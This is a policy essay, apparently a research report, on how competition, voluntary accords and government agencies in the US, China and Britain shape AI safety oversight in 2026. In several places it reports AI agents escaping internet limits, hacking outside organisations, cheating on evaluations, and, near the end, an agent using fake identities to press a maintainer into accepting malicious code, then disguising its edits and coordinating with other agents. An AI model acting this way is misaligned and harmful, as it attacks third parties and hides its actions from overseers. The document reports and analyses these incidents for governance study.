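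Later that month, another agent bypassed OpenAI's limits on internet access. Press Trust of India reported that the company then stopped all other training and evaluation involving tools for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it in internal tests.

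Anthropic found that its own models had breached real organisations during tests. In August it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had already restricted the sale of Mythos to a small group of trusted partners, to which Fortune says it added another 150 organisations in June. Restricting sales costs money, although a reputation for having a model too dangerous to sell widely may attract customers.

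### Incidents, liability, reputation or goodwill

*The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). If that is accurate, OpenAI stopped the work only after a real incident, so goodwill alone does not explain the timing. The executives may have ignored the warnings because of competition, but this is an inference, and they may have thought the warnings were wrong.

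The Hugging Face attack was also unusually hard to ignore because the victim was another company, which had already made the attack public. An accident that stayed inside OpenAI might have led to a much smaller response.

But OpenAI says the attack was not the only reason for its August measures. It had also concluded from its own assessments that Astra might have reached the Critical level. The framework had defined that level in advance, which made it harder for managers to argue that the result did not matter. Goodwill may help explain why OpenAI set such thresholds.

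The threat of lawsuits and the need for investors' trust probably mattered too. Basu reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly then seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so it had a strong interest in appearing careful. Anthropic warned potential investors in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

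Competition can therefore favour safety when customers and investors can see a failure and take their money elsewhere. It does much less to prevent dangers that nobody outside the company can see. Incidents and the publicity around them best explain the timing of the pauses, though the companies' own tests partly explain it too. If companies pause mainly after incidents, there is little reassurance that they would prevent a first serious accident that is too large to recover from.

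### Offers to slow down together

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. ANI reported that Anthropic committed unilaterally to bringing in the evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, though ETV Bharat reported that he said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

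Anthropic did not promise to slow down alone, which is consistent with its February policy. Evaluators take up relatively little of a company's time, so Altman could match the promise about evaluators without giving up his company's competitive position.

OpenAI later proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would move as confidence in safety grew. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help judge when a model has reached a limit. It has not yet said where the first limit would be or how a developer would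 pass the check.

OpenAI says that pausing hurt its competitive position and that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. Anthropic made nearly the same argument when it dropped its pledge. The two companies agree that they could be more careful under a common rule, but they give up almost nothing by proposing one until the rule takes effect. The pauses are better evidence of restraint because the companies gave something up.

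### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The one-page accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control.

On 3 December officials met the companies to agree on dates, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports:

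| Layer | What each company undertakes to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and ensure the company fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
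| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls, receive reports and ensure the company fixes problems | Aim to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

These commitments respond to part of Anthropic's collective action problem. If all six companies pay for audits, none is at a disadvantage for doing so. But, as Gan points out, the Accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

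The accord also leaves companies a lot of freedom over safety. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no auditor and there is no single testing method. Each company hires its own auditor to assess whether its controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A developer with weak controls that worked as planned could pass. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI assessments, so it could benefit from stricter requirements.

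The minimum standards might help if the companies make them strict and all apply the same ones. But the auditors are due to start a month before the standards are ready, and the board committees aim to finish their reviews by the day the standards are due. The reviews may therefore check little more than whether each company has set up a team and hired an auditor.

The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time. The Accord could have some legal effect even before then. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed. A developer that skipped the audits and then caused harm might find it harder to argue that it had acted responsibly.

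Even supporters of the Accord reacted to it differently. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. The government's follow-up may not be neutral. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, Trump created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. If an auditor found a serious problem in the leading American model, officials with that task would have a reason to play it down.

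### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how these companies and governments would have behaved without competitors. A company with no rivals would still have investors who wanted revenue and engineers who wanted to see their system work, like the scientists who stayed at Los Alamos after learning that Germany had no bomb. But it might not have published a safety policy, since Anthropic wrote its first policy partly to encourage rivals to adopt similar ones.

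Most of the records also come from the parties themselves. Anthropic explained its change of policy, OpenAI described its pauses, and the White House announced the Accord's progress. A developer that wants common rules benefits from saying that its rivals left it no choice, and one that has just had an accident benefits from presenting a pause as voluntary.

Public records also make it easier to spot a retreat on safety when a company has made promises. Anthropic published its pledge and each later version of the policy, so outsiders can compare them. A developer that never promised to pause can't break that promise, and if its staff skipped a test to meet a launch date, that may leave no public trace.

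Internal records could help show whether competition led a company to shorten its safety tests, especially if they include what managers knew about a rival's plans at the time. Researchers could also compare launches of similar models at the same company. Much shorter safety testing when a rival had just released a model would be good evidence that competition was the cause. The auditors hired under the Accord may be able to see the internal records, but the companies have not promised to let them publish what they find.

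## What the US government can build, check and control

Developers paused in 2026 mostly after accidents, and they can choose their own auditors for the audits they have promised. A government that wanted to decide for itself when to pause and who does the audits would need to be able to build or direct advanced AI, test it, protect it from theft and respond when it fails. The US government has some ability to do all four, but for each it depends heavily on the companies it would be supervising.

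### Building without the computers

Private firms own almost 94 percent of the computing capacity in the United States, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The country has 74.4 percent of the world's capacity, so the federal government and all other American owners that aren't private firms together have about 4.5 percent of the world total.

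The gap has probably widened since then. Egan and colleagues expected Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft to invest up to $320 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware later put their capital spending at about $410 billion for that year and $725 billion planned for 2026, though not all of this goes to AI. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of American output in its most expensive year. The same share of today's economy would be roughly $125 billion, about a sixth of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026.

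The government is also short of AI experts. It had its own experts on nuclear weapons because it ran the laboratories that invented them, but the people who know the most about how AI models work and fail are at the companies that build them. The general federal pay scale ends just below $200,000 a year, while leading AI researchers can earn millions.

The government has lost some of the specialists it recruited. The Biden administration hired more than 200 in a drive that began in 2023. In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed thousands of probationary employees, mostly recent recruits with weak job protection. AI teams were especially vulnerable because so many of their members were new.

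The most ambitious federal AI programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It directs the Energy Department to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories and use them to train AI models for research. AI agents would then propose hypotheses and help run experiments in fields such as nuclear fusion, materials and biotechnology. The order compares the work's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but its aim is to speed up scientific discovery, not to build AGI.

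Genesis also depends on private firms. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. One of its planned supercomputers, Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory, would have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That is very large for a scientific machine, but xAI already had 100,000 chips of the previous generation at one site in 2024. The mission should give more government researchers experience with large AI systems, which would help the state direct or test a developer's work, but the state would still be far from able to compete with one.

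### The office that tests models

CAISI began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By late October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned it to evaluate frontier models, with other agencies, for national security risks, including the risk that they could help people with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also examines Chinese models and is supposed to develop technical standards for highly secure data centres.

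The state has good reasons to do some of this testing. Only people with access to classified information can judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, which is why Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration since early 2024. Testing American models before release also gives early warning of what other models will be able to do. Egan and colleagues note that once a frontier model can do something, cheaper, foreign and openly available models can usually do it fairly soon afterwards.

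CAISI has done useful work. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in September 2025 that CAISI and UK AISI had found weaknesses in the defences meant to stop users from getting round a model's restrictions. That month CAISI also published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. It found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use, easier to manipulate with certain attacks and inclined to repeat Communist Party narratives.

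However, CAISI could see unreleased models only because their developers let it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements in 2024, and xAI signed one too, but Egan and colleagues could not establish how much Google and xAI had shared. Developers also have reasons to share less. A company that looks for dangers and reports them can appear less safe than one that keeps quiet. When Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 would sometimes try to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists, it was criticised, although later tests found similar behaviour in several rivals' models. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to help the government assess weapons risks, because the results might expose it to liability or regulation.

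Egan and colleagues want the White House to prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary access fails. The framework for the review that Trump revived in June 2026 is also voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised the framework in August without publishing it. Outsiders therefore cannot check which dangers the government tests for, or what it would do if it found one.

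CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The four companies plan capital spending of roughly $10 million every seven minutes in 2026. Egan and colleagues recommend a budget of $59.2 million. That would still be tiny by the industry's standards, but it might pay for enough specialists to test several models at once.

Besides its money problems, CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. According to an Associated Press investigation in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a new director appointed in April 2026 lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has also been its acting director since then. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the office more money and support.

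In November the same investigation, also published as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), reported that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. The information came from two former officials. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. In a race, an evaluator is most useful when it finds problems with the leading American model, which is also when the White House would have the strongest reason to suppress its findings. If CAISI published its methods and results, outsiders could at least notice such interference.

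CAISI also relies on private partners. In October the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge a model's chemistry risks. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISI. Such partnerships give a small agency expertise it could not afford to hire. But Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025, so the government should check such tests independently before relying on them.

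Testing has also become harder because companies increasingly release models as agents that carry out many steps on their own. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process yet for checking how safely they act. In his example, a tester who checks only whether an agent booked a flight would see a success, even if the agent had made a serious mistake along the way. Checking every step takes much more work, and an office with a $10 million budget can do little of it.

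### Keeping the weights from foreign spies

A government that fears losing the race has to stop its rival from copying the leading model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights and sorted attackers into five levels. The third level includes criminal groups of about ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million. The fifth is a leading state that makes the theft a top priority and gives it about 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion.

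Companies can do a lot to protect model weights from the lower levels of attacker by keeping fewer copies, limiting who can access them and watching for disloyal staff. The RAND researchers thought protection against the fifth level would probably need help from national security agencies. This is plausible because a company doesn't intercept a foreign spy service's messages or see classified warnings about its plans, and has limited means of finding out whether the service has recruited one of its engineers.

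Weights are easy to move once someone has access to them. The leading openly available models take up about one terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A thief could copy that much data in a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the data centre limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take more than nine days, giving the guards a much better chance of noticing. But a thief who could compress the weights to a tenth of their size would need less than a day, even at the limited speed.

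Government help would bring problems too, because strict vetting could exclude many of the people who do the work. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that, in 2022, 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China. Some are now American citizens, but many would struggle to get a security clearance. If they left, they might take what they knew to a rival.

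The US government has also failed to keep its own secrets safe. In 2015 it discovered that hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had stolen the background records of 21.5 million people from the federal personnel office. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency, and criminals and other states later used some of them. The government would probably protect AI better than most developers do now, but it would be a poor plan to rely on nothing leaking.

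### Responding when something fails

Egan and colleagues think the government needs three capacities to manage AI risks. It needs situational awareness to detect and understand what new systems can do, policy agility to change rules quickly when a danger appears, and incident response to contain the damage. For instance, if a new model could break into hospital networks, situational awareness would let CAISI discover this before criminals did. Policy agility would let officials delay the release or order hospitals to fix the weakness. If an attack came anyway, officials would know from a response plan who should disconnect which systems.

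The CNAS researchers found gaps in all three. They describe the AI Action Plan as a solid blueprint that leaves open who would carry out many of its measures, and with what money and legal powers. They want a working group of the agencies concerned with AI and national security, and contingency plans written before a crisis. They also recommend that AI companies help update the government's cyber incident playbooks and join regular exercises, and that each serious incident be reviewed so that others can learn from it. Players in RAND's war games had found similar gaps when they tried to shut down rogue AI agents.

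Advance warning matters because many of the remedies lie outside AI and take time to put in place. Strengthening hospital networks or producing more protective equipment against a biological attack can take months or years, while a new model can arrive in weeks, so a government that waited for conclusive evidence of harm would start too late.

Supporters of racing have their own reason to want this. Egan and colleagues point out that the United States approved no new nuclear reactors for more than 30 years after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and they believe a badly handled AI accident could produce a similar backlash. Even the America First Policy Institute, in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, argues that winning the AI race requires some functions that only the federal government can perform, though it wants officials to watch where AI is heading partly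 so they can remove rules in its way.

The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) goes further and treats recovery from accidents as a way to win. It starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which holds that in a complicated system whose parts react to each other quickly, some failures will combine in ways nobody foresaw, however good the safety devices are. AI agents make such systems faster and more complicated. A country's success therefore depends on how much of AI's benefit remains after subtracting the losses from accidents.

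Suppose advanced AI is worth $100 billion a year to a country that adopts it. Country A starts now but loses $40 billion a year to accidents. Country B starts two years later and, because it is better prepared, loses only $10 billion a year. A gains $60 billion a year and B gains $90 billion, so B's total gains match A's six years after A started and are larger from then on. These invented numbers illustrate the kind of case Jackson has in mind. The argument fails if the first country uses those two years to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and it does not apply to an accident that nobody can recover from.

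### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its other leaders, profiled in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office.

None of the four comes from AI research. Clayton is a lawyer who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, Michael was an executive at Uber, and Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. But they control useful parts of the government. Kupor could make it easier to hire technical staff, and Ferguson's agency can demand documents from companies. Clayton oversees the agencies that would have to detect foreign theft and assess foreign AI programmes.

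The Force has a limited task. It coordinates other agencies' work and has 120 days, until around the beginning of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), it is also expected to look at how companies report hacks and other AI incidents and how the government could respond better under its existing authority. It has no laboratory, and as of December its known powers are those its leaders already had in their other jobs.

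This meets part of CNAS's request, since somebody is now responsible for coordination and incidents are on the agenda. But Egan and colleagues wanted CAISI, with its technical staff, to lead the government's work on AI risk, and wanted regular reports to Congress. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that appointing Clayton and Michael treats model safety as a matter of national security and secrecy, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

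The Force is also supposed to keep the United States ahead, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports. A body with that aim may well work hard to stop theft and foreign hackers, but it is less clear that it would recommend delaying an American model that failed a safety test.

The Justice Department has set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force to work with Clayton's. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a memorandum of 13 October directs the new task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and to recommend priorities for prosecutors. At the task force's request, other parts of the department should notify it when they seek to open an investigation, and again before they seek charges or settle a case. This could prevent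 prosecutors from working against each other. It also gives early notice of any case against an American developer to a few senior officials who are supposed to help protect American leadership in AI.

The government has sometimes acted without creating new bodies. It labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over military use, and a few months later, in June 2026, it suspended foreign nationals' access to the company's models. These measures show that the government can put strong pressure on a developer it does not own. But deciding who may use a model is much easier than deciding whether the model is safe. Nationality is also a crude test of who is dangerous, because it blocks a British safety researcher as well as a foreign spy, but not an American criminal.

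### What a national project could fix

Some people think the government should run the whole effort. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the best-known proposal in 2024, and *America's Superintelligence Project* discusses how such a project might work. The government lacks the chips and the researchers, so it would almost certainly have to bring in the existing companies, by contract or by force of law, and put their work under a common command.

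The strongest argument for a single project is better security. It could move the most sensitive work to a few protected sites, and intelligence agencies could guard it as they guard their own work. At present, a foreign intelligence service can target the least secure of several laboratories, each of which has commercial reasons to hire quickly and share information widely.

A project would also have one decision-maker, which would end the kind of race between American laboratories that Gan modelled. The project could stop training without losing ground to a domestic rival, and safety researchers could study the country's best model instead of their own employer's.

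These benefits depend on how the decision-maker uses the freedom. A director ordered to beat China might use the companies' combined chips to go faster. The project would also need far more technical judgement inside the government than CAISI has today. Otherwise, its chiefs would have to rely on the same company executives as before, who would now have the state's authority behind them.

Secrecy could make mistakes harder to find. Outsiders have discovered many flaws in commercial models because millions of people use them and researchers can publish what they find. Hugging Face was free to announce that it had been attacked. In a classified project, both the attackers and the victims might have signed secrecy agreements. A scientist who thought the work unsafe might have to leave without telling colleagues why, as Joseph Rotblat did at Los Alamos.

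The other serious danger is provoking China. China has not made superintelligence a public goal, and a declared American project to reach it first would be Beijing's clearest evidence yet that it should. The effect might be smaller if Chinese leaders already assume that the American government directs its companies. But the project would be hard to hide and easy to misread, and Katzke and Futerman's argument suggests that a rival might consider sabotage if it thought the project could succeed.

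Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought weighed these effects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They were unsure whether a single project would improve security or ease the race, since it would end competition among Western developers but might intensify competition with China. They opposed it mainly because it would concentrate so much power. A government could get some of the benefits of a single project in other ways, for example by giving companies intelligence support and setting a common security standard. Several developers would still be competing, but they would remain open to scrutiny from customers, courts and the press.

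### The adoption gap

A government can also lose control of AI by using too little of it. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, written for Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argues that if AI makes companies much faster but not officials, regulators will be unable to follow what the companies are doing. She notes that private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. The Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts, so the civilian agencies that would oversee developers were especially far behind.

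Vaintrob blamed the government's lag in AI on scarce talent, slow purchasing rules, old computer systems and incentives that punish officials for trying something new. She expected the gap to grow. If AI progress keeps accelerating, an agency that always runs two years late falls further behind in capability each year.

Agencies that put off adopting AI for years might also adopt it recklessly after a crisis, installing powerful systems within weeks with little time to test them and few staff who understand them. By then they might have fewer suppliers to choose from. Vaintrob therefore wants agencies to adopt AI steadily now, with more technical staff, faster purchasing and careful testing in high-stakes areas. In case that fails, she suggests preparing teams of outside experts who could join the government in an emergency.

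More recent evidence is somewhat better. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that federal agencies were adopting AI faster, but a few large agencies still accounted for most of the use.

One reader of *The AI Adoption Gap*, commenting on LessWrong, doubted that outside teams would save much time, because officials would still have to approve their tools and train staff to use them during the crisis. Another, on the Effective Altruism Forum, wanted more attention to the risk that the government would become dependent on AI. Vaintrob accepts that suppliers could gain influence over the agencies meant to regulate them, and that rival states could see rapid American adoption as a threat and speed up too.

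The dependence problem is hard to avoid. An agency that needs a company's model for its daily work will hesitate to order the company to switch that model off. The government could reduce the risk by using several suppliers and keeping a way to do essential work without any of them. This would cost money and look wasteful until it was needed.

### Keeping the option to stop

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided that further development was too dangerous. His test case is an agreement that bans training above a set amount of computation. Governments would gather large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres and track new chips as factories made them. They would also restrict research that made the limit easier to evade, and let rival states verify all of this.

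Such a system has to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but running the finished model may take only a few. Deleting a trained model would not help much, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival that no copy survives. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could do great harm itself, substantially help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do great harm.

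He examines 15 developments that could weaken or destroy the option to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to undo. These are some of them:

| Development | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| AI chips spread to places that nobody can track | With difficulty |
| Developers learn to train one model across many small sites | With difficulty |
| Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a dangerous model | Almost impossible |
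| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Society comes to depend on AI | With difficulty |
| AI companies gain political influence | Yes |
| States refuse international inspections | Yes |

Better algorithms could end the chance to stop even if every chip stayed where it was. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 100 chips in a little over six years at the lower rate, or in about 20 months at the higher rate. A government that planned to race for several years and then stop might wait too long, and racing would itself help to improve algorithms faster.

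A secret national project could give Washington firmer control over American AI, but it could also make later restraint harder by making an agreement with Beijing more difficult to verify. Barnett points out that states may refuse to let inspectors see classified research programmes or the chips in military data centres, and that rivals would then be unable to confirm that those states had stopped.

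His remedies are meant to be much less burdensome than a halt. Governments would track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and keep chip manufacturing in a few countries. They would also encourage small users to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. These remedies have political drawbacks. Steering small users towards renting would give the biggest cloud companies even more of the market. The later agreement would probably also require tracking researchers or restricting what they may study, which would seriously intrude on scientific freedom.

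Barnett's proposals also matter less to a government that accepts less certainty, such as one that relies on lawsuits and company reports. He wants action before the evidence is clear because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. But a government would still need a way to judge when to use the option it had preserved. He recommends requiring developers to report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and chip stocks. In the United States, CAISI is still the agency best suited to reading those reports.

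## The capacity of China, Britain, the European Union and smaller states

The US government depends on private companies for chips, expertise and access to new models, but it has authority over them. Most other governments have to manage the same risks from models that foreign companies train abroad. China is the main exception, because it has leading developers of its own.

### China's electricity, chips and researchers

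China has plenty of electricity. It generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than twice the American total, and added roughly 360 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity that year.

China's main constraint is chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2025 that China had about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, a fifth of the American share. Making the best chips requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it has never been allowed to sell one to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype. It could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip, which the government aimed to achieve by 2028. Meanwhile, Chinese developers use weaker domestic chips, rent foreign ones, and buy foreign chips that are either licensed by Washington or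 smuggled in.

China also educates more leading AI researchers than it keeps. MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 47 percent of the world's top AI researchers had earned their first degree in China, but only 28 percent worked there.

Despite these limits, Chinese models are not far behind American ones. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed American models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The same month, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found it trailed the leading American models.

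These figures compare release dates, so they leave out models that developers have not released. Anthropic sold Mythos only to selected partners at first, and other American companies may hold stronger models back for longer. The gap between the two countries could therefore be wider than their released models suggest. Gan also assumed a lag of about six months in the main example of a joint pause, in which cooperation could last less than two years.

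The Chinese state has several ways to direct developers it doesn't own. It decides which chatbots may serve the public, its funds invest in AI companies, and a 2017 law requires organisations to help its intelligence services. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Beijing would face fewer legal obstacles than Washington to pooling companies' chips and staff in a national project.

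### What Chinese authorities test for

Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the system. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with content that undermines state power and including discrimination, trade secrets and copyright. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable.

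A test like this is much better at detecting chatbots that insult the Chinese Communist Party than agents that break into computers. It also covers only services offered to the public, so a company can train a powerful model and use it internally without an assessment.

Some Chinese institutions test for the dangers that concern CAISI and UK AISI. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published results for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It concluded that no model had crossed its red lines. But the laboratory also trains models, so it isn't fully independent. Chinese institutions founded the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes, but it is a network of existing bodies and can't order a company to hand over a model.

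### Central authority and bad news

China's leaders can shut down a business very quickly. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. In July 2021, the government banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry. An American president who tried either would probably have spent years in court. However, neither case mattered to China's rivalry with the United States, and Beijing might hesitate much longer before acting against its best AI developer.

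Leaders also have to find out that something is wrong. In December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a new illness. Police reprimanded him a few days later for spreading rumours, and the government did not confirm until 20 January that the disease spread between people. Local officials had reasons to keep bad news from their superiors, as did the managers at Mayak who hid plutonium from theirs.

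Beijing has tried to deal with this by making companies report problems to the government, and on paper few governments would hear of an accident sooner. Since September 2021, companies have had two days to tell the industry ministry about security flaws in their products. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a serious cyber incident.

The rules can also discourage people from warning anyone else. In late 2021, engineers at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used worldwide, and told the volunteers who maintained it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. A Chinese engineer who discovered that an AI agent had attacked a foreign hospital might remember this and wait for instructions before contacting the hospital.

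Central authority probably makes it easier for China to carry out a decision to stop, but harder to learn in time that stopping is necessary. Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their best models, and Beijing cannot delete copies that have already been downloaded.

### Britain can test what it cannot build

UK AISI said in June 2026 that it had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion and tests leading models before their release. Its chief technology officer used to work at OpenAI, and its chief scientist has led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so Britain has at least partly solved the hiring problem that the US government faces.

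Its work in 2026 suggests that it can find problems developers might miss or prefer not to publish. In February it introduced an automated way of generating attacks on the best-defended AI systems. In July it reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. In September it found that OpenAI's Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported that Astra did so in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

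An AI agent can often solve harder problems when it has more computing power, so a test that uses little of it may make a dangerous model look harmless. UK AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An evaluator with a small budget could therefore give false reassurance even if it follows the usual standards.

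UK AISI has access to AI companies only because they agree to it. Britain has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that all include commitments to work with the institute, and the institute describes its model security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. If one of these companies decided that a rival was too close to allow time for testing, UK AISI could complain but could not delay the launch.

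Britain also depends on these companies for biosecurity. The October 2026 Budget created a biosecurity programme that will receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the industry association techUK. The maximum is three times UK AISI's annual budget. A government that receives so much from two developers may find it harder to publish embarrassing results about them.

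Britain has little prospect of building a frontier model itself. Its Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to invest in British companies, and the Budget added £140 million. Government Technology's *£1.1 billion to back chip firms* describes a plan for British AI hardware that includes £750 million for a national supercomputer. Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft planned to spend about 700 times that in 2026. techUK welcomed the money for sovereign AI but called it modest by global standards.

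Most of the new British money is for security. UK AISI will get another £120 million, nearly twice its current annual budget. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that a further £40 million will set up a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. Britain needs a unit like this soon. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a common programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

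### UK AISI's own incident

In July 2026 the British testers had an accident of their own. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that they were comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an AI agent attempts a task such as finding a protected piece of data. They ran seven models a total of 122 times. To see what a capable attacker could do, they gave the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters.

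In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used these identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Another agent left messages online offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

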